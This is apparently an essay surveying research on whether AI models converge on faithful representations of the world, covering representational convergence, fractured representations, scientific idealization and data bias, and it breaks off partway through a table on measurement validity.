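In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because counting neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items, as a global measure that ignores distances. In the example above, the vision model's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to lorry. Model A's tree has three of the same links but joins the animals to the vehicles through the cat.

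Agreement on these trees was above chance in all 204 pairs after the correction, and it generally rose with capability. You and colleagues then gave a shared link less weight the more the two models differed on its length. Under a strict setting, where a 1 percent difference in length cuts a link's weight to 37 percent, only 5.8 percent of the neighbour agreement and 5.5 percent of the tree agreement remained. Under the most lenient setting, where the same cut requires one length to be 2.7 times the other, 86 and 83 percent remained. More tellingly, the rise with capability flattened as the setting became stricter.

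In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that agreement between models' trees mostly reflects agreement about nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of the links the models shared. They make up all three shared links in the five-item example. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would produce, but the researchers could not establish that this number increased with model size.

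Shi and colleagues also question whether global agreement vanishes. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and a correction applied to the best match depends on the layers where chance is highest. If that level grows faster than the score, the correction can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of four families, so global convergence remains an open question.

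The neighbour trend is also less reliable than it looked. In another model family, BLOOMZ, normalising the states differently changed the trend at the middle layers from 0.84 to −0.92. Such families contain only a few model sizes, and a trend whose sign depends on how the states are normalised is weak evidence that larger models are converging on the structure of the world.

Agreement also depends on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Koepke and colleagues, found that neighbour agreement collapses on larger collections unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. When Shi and colleagues went from 256 images to 16,384 but kept to ten neighbours, the typical score for a vision model and a language model likewise fell, from 0.091 to 0.0085. The score expected by chance fell proportionally more, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the models went from about twice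 the chance level to about fourteen times. The models agree much more on broad groupings than on fine distinctions. For example, the ten images nearest to a photograph of a beagle might include most of the dogs in a small collection but only beagles on lawns in a large one, where separately trained models seldom pick the same ten.

### Agreement without learning

Even agreement well above chance need not come from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Training made the models less alike on two measures. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained networks with random weights and 0.612 between trained models, and the score for shared neighbours was 0.592 for untrained networks and 0.435 for trained models.

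Networks of similar design that read the same text can evidently have similar states before they have learned anything. This weakens the evidence for convergence that comes from comparing language models with each other. It matters less for comparisons between images and captions, because the two networks receive quite different inputs. The original hypothesis could also still be true, since it is about what happens as trained models improve. Training could first make models less alike and then, as they become more capable, make them somewhat more alike again.

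Usama and Chang's other comparison is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

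Design also affects which models converge. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in simulated tasks such as steering through a maze or pushing an object. Each network received its images through one of several ready-made vision systems. The networks whose vision systems were based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, grew more alike in most tasks. The network whose vision system used ResNet, an older design, did not become more like them.

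Poor performance doesn't fully explain the ResNet version's result. It was the worst at most of the tasks, but in the maze it succeeded 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than three transformer versions that closely agreed with the reference network. So a model can do a task about as well as others and still arrange its states differently.

### What agreement says about accuracy

Agreement between models is stronger evidence of accuracy when the models are more independent. Suppose two models each name the right country for a town 90 percent of the time, and spread their mistakes evenly over four other countries. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 81 percent of the time and both give the same wrong answer only 0.25 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 99.7 percent of the time. If both learned their answers from the same encyclopedia, they would always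 agree but still be right only 90 percent of the time.

Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Many learn from overlapping collections of web text, share the transformer design and are trained in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like systems and the available hardware may also make models more alike. They expect larger models to make fewer false statements, but only if the training data are diverse and lose little information about the world. They also expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data more faithfully instead of exaggerating them. Such a model has converged on its data, whether or not the data are right. If most texts put Denby in the wrong country, better models could converge on the same mistake.

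Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement between models does not determine what their states are about, a problem that independent data would not remove. If a state occurs both for dogs and for horses in poor light, the disjunction problem arises again, and finding the same state in a second model does not solve it. Both models would group the badly lit horse with the dogs, and this would raise their score on every measure of agreement.

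Landau and Keren argue that to settle what such states represent, researchers would have to identify the particular states that carry the content, trace how later parts of the network use them, and show how they contribute to success and failure at a task. Without that work, the evidence supports a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They may even be converging on one statistical model of whatever produces their data. For example, several models might all place Corfe close to Denby, either because the towns are 10 kilometres apart or because the same newspapers write about both. Researchers could not tell which explanation was correct by finding another model that agreed.

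## The view that models hold useful fragments instead of one coherent picture

Models that agree on which things are alike could still store what they have learned in disconnected pieces. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) defines "representational optimism" as the belief that internal representations improve on their own as networks grow and perform better, and counts the work of Huh and colleagues as an example. The paper proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that standard training tends to split one piece of knowledge into several and to mix together things that should be independent, even when the network's outputs are perfect.

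### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main evidence for this view comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour of that pixel. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's outputs. Nobody could produce such a record for a language model.

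Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked. The program then randomly altered the networks that had produced those pictures to make the next generation. The networks started small and occasionally gained new units and connections. Nobody set a target, and users could continue from pictures that others had published. In one line of descent, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th generations, then something like a face, and eventually a skull.

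Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a network of the same design with random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual way of reducing the loss, to copy the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical. Because the networks have the same design and give the same answers everywhere, design and performance can't explain any difference inside them.

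Each unit also has a value at every pixel, so its values form an image. In the evolved network, these images are simple and mostly symmetric, and particular units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the images are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final layer.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted the skull.

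In a simplified example, suppose a network draws a face using horizontal positions from −1 to 1, with the eyes at −0.3 and 0.3. If an early unit removes the minus sign, later units receive 0.3 for both eyes and can use one rule, "dark at 0.3". Changing the rule to 0.4 moves both eyes outwards. Another network could draw the same face with separate rules for −0.3 and 0.3, but changing one of them would move only one eye.

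The network with separate rules is fractured because it stores one regularity in two places that can change independently. Entanglement is the opposite fault. In a network trained to draw an apple, changing a single weight often changed the stem, body and colour together, while the evolved version had a weight that only swung the stem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) locates the problem in the gap between observation and intervention, since two representations can produce the same outputs but respond differently when changed.

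The trained network still looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its main directions of variation, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because networks can store features as directions across many units, so a network might be organised even if its individual units look disorganised.

It is much less clear that the result applies to large models. The paper compares only three pictures: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. People chose which pictures to breed, and people tend to like symmetry, so their choices may have selected for the tidiness the researchers later found. A network that draws only one skull also has room to store both halves separately, whereas a language model is trained on a vast number of texts that involve counting. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training one network on many skulls might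 unify its representation, but leave that experiment to others.

### Hints from language models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes mostly from outputs. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. It may have one procedure for adding or several that all work, and the skull example shows that we can't tell which from correct outputs alone.

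In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. This is weaker evidence of fragmented representations, because replacing words, unlike replacing numbers, can make a sentence ungrammatical. Studies of model internals give more direct support. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule about numbers near 40 and 50, and a network trained on the board game Othello relies on many local rules.

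### Freeborn's fractured understanding

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that these systems understand things, but in fragments. On his account, a system understands a property of a domain if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable links connect this model to the domain, and the system can use the model to make reliable predictions. The links include how the system encodes its inputs and how its outputs become claims about the domain.

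A regularity is real, in this sense, if it makes the data shorter to describe and helps to predict them. If L is the length of a description, D the data and H the proposed regularity, the first requirement is

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(D | H) is the length of whatever the regularity leaves unexplained. Consider adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. A table of answers needs 12,769 entries, but the rule fits in one sentence. A system that only stores the table has memorised the sums without understanding them.

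One of Freeborn's examples uses the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first network learned how the planet's position in the sky changes with the date. It captured real patterns, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but nothing in it corresponded to the shape of an orbit. In a second version, the network had to find the properties of an ellipse, and fixed geometrical rules turned these into positions in the sky. This version found a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (departure from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 and 0.093. But Freeborn had built in the ellipse, which was Kepler's discovery, so the network only had to find which ellipse fit the observations.

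The first Mars network can illustrate all three ways in which Freeborn thinks deep learning usually falls short of the scientific ideal:

- Its variables are not the natural ones for the domain. It relates dates to angles and has no variable for the orbit.
- It does not derive its predictions from anything more basic, as Newton derived Kepler's ellipses from a law of gravitation.
- It unifies very little. Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets, so evidence about one supports predictions about the other, but a curve fitted to Mars is no help with Venus.

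Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because flexible networks can fit the same data in many ways, and gradual improvement often produces a patchwork first. Once the loss is low, little in training pushes the network to reorganise. Huh and colleagues disagree on this point, since they expect the bias towards simple solutions to grow stronger in larger networks.

Human knowledge is often patchy too, as Freeborn accepts. A physicist who knows the equations of motion still catches a ball by feel, and would probably miss it on the Moon, even though the equations work there too. Fragmentation therefore doesn't separate machines from people, but it still limits where either can be relied on.

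### Training for a more unified representation

If standard training leaves a network fractured, a different kind of training might prevent it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that compresses the main network's activations, in some experiments to only two numbers, and then tries to reconstruct them. The main network's loss becomes

task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

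where λ sets the strength of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so this rewards the main network for having them. In networks trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, the units became more symmetric, though not in every run.

The researchers also tested the method on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems for training. Networks often solve the training problems early and only much later begin to solve new ones, which is called grokking. With a standard penalty on large weights, the median network took 98,000 steps to get 99 percent of the unseen problems right. Adding the best version of the new method cut this to 8,000 steps.

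This shows that gradient descent can produce more regular representations, but it also counts slightly against the fracture view, because all eight networks without the new method eventually solved the unseen problems. Eight networks trained without any penalty also solved them, after a median of about 1.26 million steps, although Freeborn writes that such a network would go on memorising indefinitely. Ordinary training can therefore find a simple rule slowly, at least when that one rule covers every case. Sheppard and colleagues tested only small networks.

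*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect somewhat orderly representations without special training. Ten independent things with three possible states each have 59,049 combinations. A network would need that many dimensions to give each combination its own, but only 20 to track the ten things separately. This saving depends on the things being independent, or nearly so.

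### Looking for separate mechanisms

Researchers can look for fracture in a language model by finding its circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest of the model is disabled. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They then tested whether one variant's circuit also worked on another variant of the same task.

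| Task | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives a gift | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Say which object is in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Add two numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In fewer than a third of the 136 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. The many results where transfer worked in only one direction are ambiguous, because the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other.

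In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show how comparing circuits can mislead. They extracted 75 circuits from five smaller models for a task of copying from a repeated sequence, using words that ranged from common to rare. The circuits for common and rare words looked different but were largely interchangeable. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words produced different circuits.

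The two results are compatible, because a model may well use one mechanism for copying and several for keeping track of objects in boxes. Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits work on other variants as well as whether they look alike. Continuing a sequence was the only task where, in every pair, each circuit worked on the other's variant.

Overlap between circuits is also weak evidence that a model has one coherent picture. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components overlap even for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task.

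### Uneven errors and edits that do not spread

The fracture view predicts that a model's errors will depend on irrelevant details, as GPT-3's sums depended on whether it was adding pencils or chickens. The convergence view allows for this but gives no particular reason to expect it. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Dong and colleagues in which GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3 percent when prompts were reworded without changing their meaning. That fits the prediction, but a model with one sound procedure would show the same pattern if it sometimes misread the prompt.

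Sheppard and colleagues also cite other researchers' findings that language models have regular internal patterns for days of the week, colours and counting. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data are scarce. If so, errors should be most uneven on rarely discussed topics.

The second prediction is that changing one fact in a fractured model may leave related answers unchanged. Suppose an engineer edits a model's weights so that it places Denby in the eastern country. If the model has a single representation of Denby's location, its answers about the town's currency and road signs should change too. A fractured model might name the new country when asked directly but still give the old currency. Kumar and colleagues similarly predict that if a model has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and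 in physics, learning a better method for one will not improve the other.

The evidence on this is indirect and mixed. Results from Rai and colleagues suggest that editing only the circuit for the first object in a list would miss part of what the model uses for the eighth. On the other hand, when Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude, the capital it named changed too. But they changed an internal state while the model answered one question, not a fact stored in its weights. Neither experiment edited a stored fact and then checked related ones, so the prediction remains open.

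Redundant circuits could also stop an edit from spreading. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that several circuits with little overlap can each account for the same ability. If an edit changes only one of them, the others may keep producing the old answer, even to the question the engineer set out to correct. In a fractured model, by contrast, the correction should hold for that question but fail in particular other contexts, such as questions about shopping in Denby.

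## The view that useful models must simplify and distort

Some models would be less useful if they matched the world more closely. Flat maps of the Earth are an example. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1827 that nobody can flatten a sphere without stretching or tearing it. A mapmaker therefore has to choose a projection, a rule for drawing the globe on a flat sheet that keeps some of its properties and distorts others.

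Gerardus Mercator's 1569 map projection preserves angles, so a ship that keeps to one compass bearing follows a straight line on the map, and a navigator can plot the course with a ruler. But the projection distorts size. The circle of latitude at 60 degrees is half as long as the equator, yet the map shows both at the same width, which doubles east–west lengths at that latitude. To preserve angles, north–south lengths there must double too, so areas appear four times too large. In general, lengths grow by a factor of 1 / cos(latitude). Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is 14 times its size. An equal-area projection would show Greenland at the correct relative size, but the ship's course would no longer be a straight line.

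Mercator's map is accurate for steering but distorts the relative sizes of countries. The fourth view of learned models is that any useful internal representation also distorts something, and that whether a distortion is a fault depends on what the representation is for.

### Falsehoods kept on purpose

Philosophers of science developed this view for models that people build. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, defines idealizations as assumptions scientists make without regard for whether they are true, often knowing they are false. The ideal gas law, for instance, assumes that gas particles have no size and exert no forces on each other. No such gas exists, but the law roughly predicts the pressure of most real gases unless they are very cold or compressed. Potochnik argues that scientists need such false assumptions because any event has too many causes to follow and because people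 understand the world by grasping simple patterns in it.

Biologists often assume that a population is infinite. In a real population, a gene can become more common by luck, which biologists call genetic drift, but in an infinite population luck averages out. So the assumption helps someone studying natural selection but is useless to someone studying drift. Potochnik concludes that whether a falsehood is acceptable depends on its role in the model and on the model's purpose.

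Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that "felicitous falsehoods" are part of scientific understanding, not just aids to reaching it. One of her examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model, which assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration. If 60 percent of the copies of a gene are version A and 40 percent are version B, the model predicts that 36 percent of individuals have two copies of A, 48 percent have one of each and 16 percent have two of B. A biologist who finds only 30 percent with one of each can infer that at least one assumption fails badly in that population and look for which one. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin adds that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand population biology.

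*Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* replies that a model's falsehoods have only instrumental value and provide no understanding in themselves. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, points out that biologists still explain cooperation with game theory even when more accurate genetic models are available. The genetic detail would hide a pattern that bacteria and governments share. The disagreement matters little for judging a trained network, because both sides accept that a good model must be accurate about something and may be false about other things.

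### Abstractions and the questions they answer

An idealization adds something false, whereas an abstraction leaves something out. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries that can answer a chosen set of questions about a system. To measure how well it does so, one takes the most uncertain description of the whole system that still agrees with the summaries (the maximum entropy distribution) and compares its answers with the true ones. The "leakiness" of the abstraction is the average difference:

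leakiness = Σ P(question) × D[ true answer ‖ answer from the summaries ],

where P(question) is how often the question comes up and D is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

A summary of the road with Alton, Burley, Corfe and Denby at 0, 10, 30 and 40 kilometres might record only the towns' order and the positions of the two end towns. It always shows which of two towns lies further east, so no information needed for that question is lost. A reader who uses it to judge whether Alton or Corfe is nearer to Burley can only give each a 50 percent chance. The true answer is Alton, so the loss is one bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. If both questions are equally common, the average loss is half a bit. Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes how much loss of this kind is unavoidable when a description is shortened.

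An idealized map of the road might space the towns evenly, as many metro maps do. It would still get the order right but would show Burley equally far from Alton and Corfe. The summary leaves open which of the two is closer to Burley, while the evenly spaced map gets this wrong, and a user who doesn't know the convention has no warning. One model can be both an abstraction and an idealization. For example, a frictionless plane omits nearly everything about a real surface and also sets its friction to zero.

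Millidge shows that a summary can answer every question about a system perfectly only in special cases, such as a bell curve, whose average and spread determine everything else about it. For most systems, a short description that is perfect for one set of questions will be inaccurate for another.

### Distortions that cannot be removed one by one

Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be divided into an accurate part that makes them succeed and a false part that distorts only what is irrelevant. The theory behind the ideal gas law, for example, assumes that particles move randomly and independently of one another. This lets physicists work out how fast the particles move using the central limit theorem, by which many independent random effects add up to a bell curve. Without the false assumption, the mathematics no longer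 applies, and no separate accurate part remains. Idealizations can also distort relevant features, as when population models leave out genetic drift, which affects every real population.

Correcting only part of a distorted model can create new errors. If a printer shrank Greenland to its proper size on a Mercator map and left the rest alone, a gap would open between Greenland and Canada, and bearings across it would be wrong. Something similar could happen in the network that places the four towns at 100, 110, 130 and 140. If an engineer tried to correct Burley's position by changing it to 10, this would put Burley west of Alton, and the network would start giving wrong answers about which town is further east.

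Some distortions can be removed in steps, however. The van der Waals equation adds two constants to the ideal gas law, one for the size of the particles and one for the attraction between them, and fits real gases better. Rice allows that replacing an idealization may produce a modified or different model. His argument therefore shows only that removing a distortion may mean rebuilding what depends on it, not that the distortion is permanent.

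### The key to a map

Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, question whether such models are false at all. They set out three claims that cannot all be true: that only truth is acceptable in science, that people should read scientific models literally, and that many acceptable models are literally false. Elgin rejects the first, and Frigg and Nguyen reject the second. People don't read maps literally, for example. If Chicago and London are 40 centimetres apart on a world map with a scale of 1 millimetre to 10 miles, readers take the distance to be 4,000 miles.

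They call such a rule a key. It connects features of the model with the features a user should attribute to the world. A car's wing mirror is convex and makes the cars behind look smaller, so manufacturers often engrave it with a warning that objects are closer than they appear. Drivers who follow the warning learn something true from a distorted image, though they would misjudge the distance if they ignored it. The Mercator map works the same way for anyone who knows to halve lengths at 60 degrees latitude. Nguyen concludes in *It's not a game* (2019) that idealized models may distort their targets without misrepresenting them.

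Any map is accurate if its key can be chosen freely enough. Suppose a network places the four towns at 0, 20, 25 and 40. A table that converts 20 to 10 and 25 to 30 would make every position correct, but then all the information about the road would be in the table. A key helps only if it is a general rule that also works for places that weren't used to write it. Mercator's formula does, and so would "subtract 100" for the network with towns at 100, 110, 130 and 140.

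### Trained networks as toy models

Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* applies these ideas to machine learning by comparing trained networks with toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealized. Networks are not simple, but Sullivan finds idealizations at every stage of making and using them. Developers shrink photographs of moles to 299 by 299 pixels, training may not find the best solution, and the finished network may rely on stand-ins for the real causes. Duede's *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) likewise concludes that deep learning models represent their targets and are best understood as highly idealized models.

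Her main example of a toy model is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can be in the minority among its neighbours without moving. The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not whether they did so in any real one. Limited evidence on that came only years later.

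In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. She argues that it limits what people can learn from a network more than opacity does, and compares three networks whose inner workings are equally obscure:

- A network that classifies photographs of moles has a strong link to its target, because doctors already know a great deal about how melanoma looks. It is unreliable on darker skin, since most of its training images showed white skin.
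- Deep Patient predicts illnesses from medical records. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that routine check-ups were the reason, since so many patients have the test anyway. The network may therefore partly track doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A third network compared photographs from dating sites and picked out which of two people identified as gay, with an accuracy score of 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women. Its makers offered this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

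The comparison shows that opacity alone doesn't determine what people can learn from a network, but opacity can still be harmful. Suppose doctors tend to put a ruler beside moles that worry them, and the first network has learned to spot rulers. Medical knowledge about melanoma wouldn't support that method. To rule this out, someone has to look inside the network or test it on altered photographs. In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan accepts that higher stakes call for more transparency as well as more outside evidence.

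Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks the comparison with toy models is too optimistic. Trained networks are already grounded in data, but people don't know the causes behind the correlations the networks find, and more data of the same kind may not reveal those causes. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that in the complex settings where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms fit the same observations, so successful prediction is weak evidence for any of them.

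### A network comes without a key

Biologists know that the infinite population in their model is false because they put it there, and the developers of the mole classifier know that they shrank the photographs. But nobody chose the distortions that arise in training, and there may be no list of them. If an idealization has to be deliberate, these distortions are not idealizations. Sullivan accepts that the key to a trained network may be unknown.

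Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, makes this the main objection to her account. Scientists who use a toy model divide it into parts, agree on what each part stands for and reason from the parts to the world. Users of an ordinary neural network do none of this and just read its output. Kieval adds that the network, not the scientist, uses its internal representations. The network could therefore still contain a key, meaning a rule for interpreting them. For example, if later layers subtract 100 from every town's position on the map, they recover the correct positions even if no person knows the rule.

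Researchers can try to recover such a rule. Gurnee and Tegmark's formula for reading coordinates from Llama-2 is in effect a proposed key. Causal abstraction, which checks whether a simpler description of a network predicts the effects of interventions on it, is a stricter test. Kieval objects that these methods explain the network and not its target. This is too strong for the coordinate formula, which gives locations for real places that can be checked against an atlas. But the researchers needed an atlas to fit the formula, and the formula tended to misplace any country they had left out, so it is of little use to someone who wants to learn geography from the network.

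Kieval's remedy is to build knowledge of the target into the network's design. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, includes a constraint based on the triangle inequality, under which the distance between two parts of a protein cannot exceed the length of a route through a third. This constraint gives scientists some reason to trust what the network has learned even if they cannot read it, but it covers only the errors that somebody thought to exclude. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that people mostly build machine learning models without drawing on the theory of the field where they use them.

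### Accurate enough for what?

Potochnik's test of acceptability requires a purpose, and Millidge's formula requires the frequency of each question. Mercator could supply both because he made his map for sailors, but a chatbot's developers cannot foresee most of what people will ask it. Pretraining provides a purpose of sorts, predicting text, but this gives most weight to whatever people write about most. The map that Barenholtz found in the smallest Llama-2 model may be enough to continue most sentences about a town, but it is too coarse for sending an ambulance there.

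One reply uses Huh and colleagues' argument that each additional training task further limits how much a model can distort what it represents. Training on more tasks should make the model more accurate on questions that resemble those tasks. But a network has limited capacity, and few systems have a short summary that answers every question about them, so the model will still answer some questions less accurately.

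A network could also keep several maps and use whichever suits the question. Potochnik expects science as a whole to work this way, using different and even inconsistent idealizations for different aims, without ending in a single coherent account. In a network, this might look like the fragmentation that Kumar and colleagues describe. But separate pieces make sense when they serve different purposes, as a metro map and a road map of the same towns do. Adding chickens is the same task as adding pencils, so GPT-3's uneven results are a fault.

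The most practical reply is to state the purpose when someone deploys the model. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise referral letters can decide which errors matter and test for those, even if the developers never considered hospitals. The results would apply only to that task, so the hospital would have to test again before using the same model to choose drug doses, just as years of safe navigation with a Mercator chart don't show that it depicts Greenland's size accurately.

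## The view that models inherit their makers' categories and records

The fifth view of learned models is that they inherit the errors in their records and categories, and often make them worse. Models that describe people usually learn from records kept for other purposes, such as arrest records, medical bills or photo captions, and sorted into categories that people chose.

### A lens made of data

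*The Nooscope manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2020) compares machine learning to a telescope or microscope. "Nooscope" combines the Greek for "knowledge" and "examine". In this comparison, the training data are the light source, the learning algorithm compresses the light, and the finished model is a lens that bends and scatters it towards the world. The paper distinguishes three kinds of bias. Historical bias exists in society before anyone collects data, dataset bias enters when people select and label examples, and algorithmic bias arises when training amplifies the other two.

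One of their examples is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that researchers long used to train and compare vision networks. Its makers downloaded pictures from the web, took the categories from an existing word database, and paid anonymous workers a few cents per task to label the pictures. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen found that one category for pictures of people was "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". A network could learn to apply that label exactly as the workers did, even though nothing about a stranger's photograph makes the person in it a loser.

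Other inherited errors are easier to check. When a Google programmer generated pictures by running an ImageNet-trained network in reverse, every dumbbell had a human arm attached.

Pasquinelli and Joler blame most of the distortion on compression. ImageNet takes up about 150 gigabytes, and a network trained on it takes up 92 megabytes, about 1/1,600 as much. They treat this ratio as a partial measure of the distortion. The ratio is a poor measure, because a rule for adding numbers is far shorter than a table of sums but loses no information. They also object that AI is a map "without community access and community consent". This objection is about who controls the map, and it would apply even if the map were accurate.

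### Why people are hard to model

Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, gives a reason to expect distortion however good the records are. People and societies are complex systems, which keep changing and have no clear boundary. Following the philosopher Paul Cilliers, she argues that nobody can compress such a system without losing some of its complexity, or be certain that what they left out was irrelevant. A perfect model would have to be as complex as the system itself. Modellers therefore choose what to keep according to their purpose. The best model of a human being can be a portrait for remembering a friend, a mannequin for buying clothes, or a pig for studying biology.

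Birhane cites a test by Salganik and colleagues, in which machine learning researchers used a rich dataset to predict how the lives of children from vulnerable families would turn out. Even the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark.

The argument from complexity shows that no model of a person can be perfect, but not that a simple model is wrong about the one question it was built to answer. Birhane accepts that people's general behaviour can be predictable under certain conditions, and she does not oppose all prediction. Her stronger point is that predictions about people change what happens to them. Forecasting a gas's pressure doesn't affect the gas, but an applicant whom an employer rejects because of a forecast never gets the chance to prove it wrong.

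### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, make this view more precise by distinguishing three "spaces". The construct space contains the properties that a decision should depend on, as they really are. The observed space contains the measurements that stand in for those properties, and the decision space contains the outcomes. A university might want to know how determined its applicants are (the construct), have only their questionnaire scores (the observation), and use those scores to admit or reject applicants (the decision).

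Suppose two districts of equal size, Northside and Southside, each have 100 offences a year. Police record 40 of them in Northside and 20 in Southside, because Northside has twice as many patrols. A model that fits the records perfectly gives the same figures, so it shows twice as much crime in Northside even though the districts have the same amount. Testing the model against the records would not reveal this error.

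Friedler and colleagues measure such a mismatch by comparing distances. The distortion is the smallest number ρ for which

| d(p, q) − d′(p′, q′) | ≤ ρ

holds for every pair, where d(p, q) is the real distance between two cases and d′(p′, q′) is the distance between their records. The two districts are 0 offences apart in reality and 20 apart in the records, so the distortion is 20. If police had recorded 30 offences in each district, they would still have missed 70 percent of them, but the distortion would be zero. The comparison would be right even though both totals were wrong, like the map that placed every town 100 kilometres too far east.

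Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when the records distort differences between groups much more than differences within them.

New data may not reveal the error. Suppose each of the 60 patrols records one offence a year, and the police chief assigns patrols in proportion to the model's forecast. Forty patrols go to Northside and record 40 offences, and 20 go to Southside and record 20. The model correctly predicts recorded offences every year, however much crime each district actually has.

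Whether the model's internal state for Northside is wrong depends on what it represents. If training selected it for tracking police records, it is correct, and the officials who read it as a measure of crime are mistaken. Adjusting the model's outputs to make them fairer may not help. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which proposes one such adjustment, acknowledges that the method works on the records and can correct a biased measurement only if the "ground truth" it relies on is close to reality.

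### Testing whether a record measures the right thing

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow their tests from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. The first test is reliability, which means that results stay similar when the thing being measured hasn't changed. A model of teaching quality gave one New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching seldom changes that much in a year.

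Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property people take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish several kinds of evidence for it, which the two districts can illustrate.

| Kind of validity | Question | Answer for the two districts |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes; some districts do have twice as much crime as others |
| Content | Does the record cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No; it omits every offence that police did not record |
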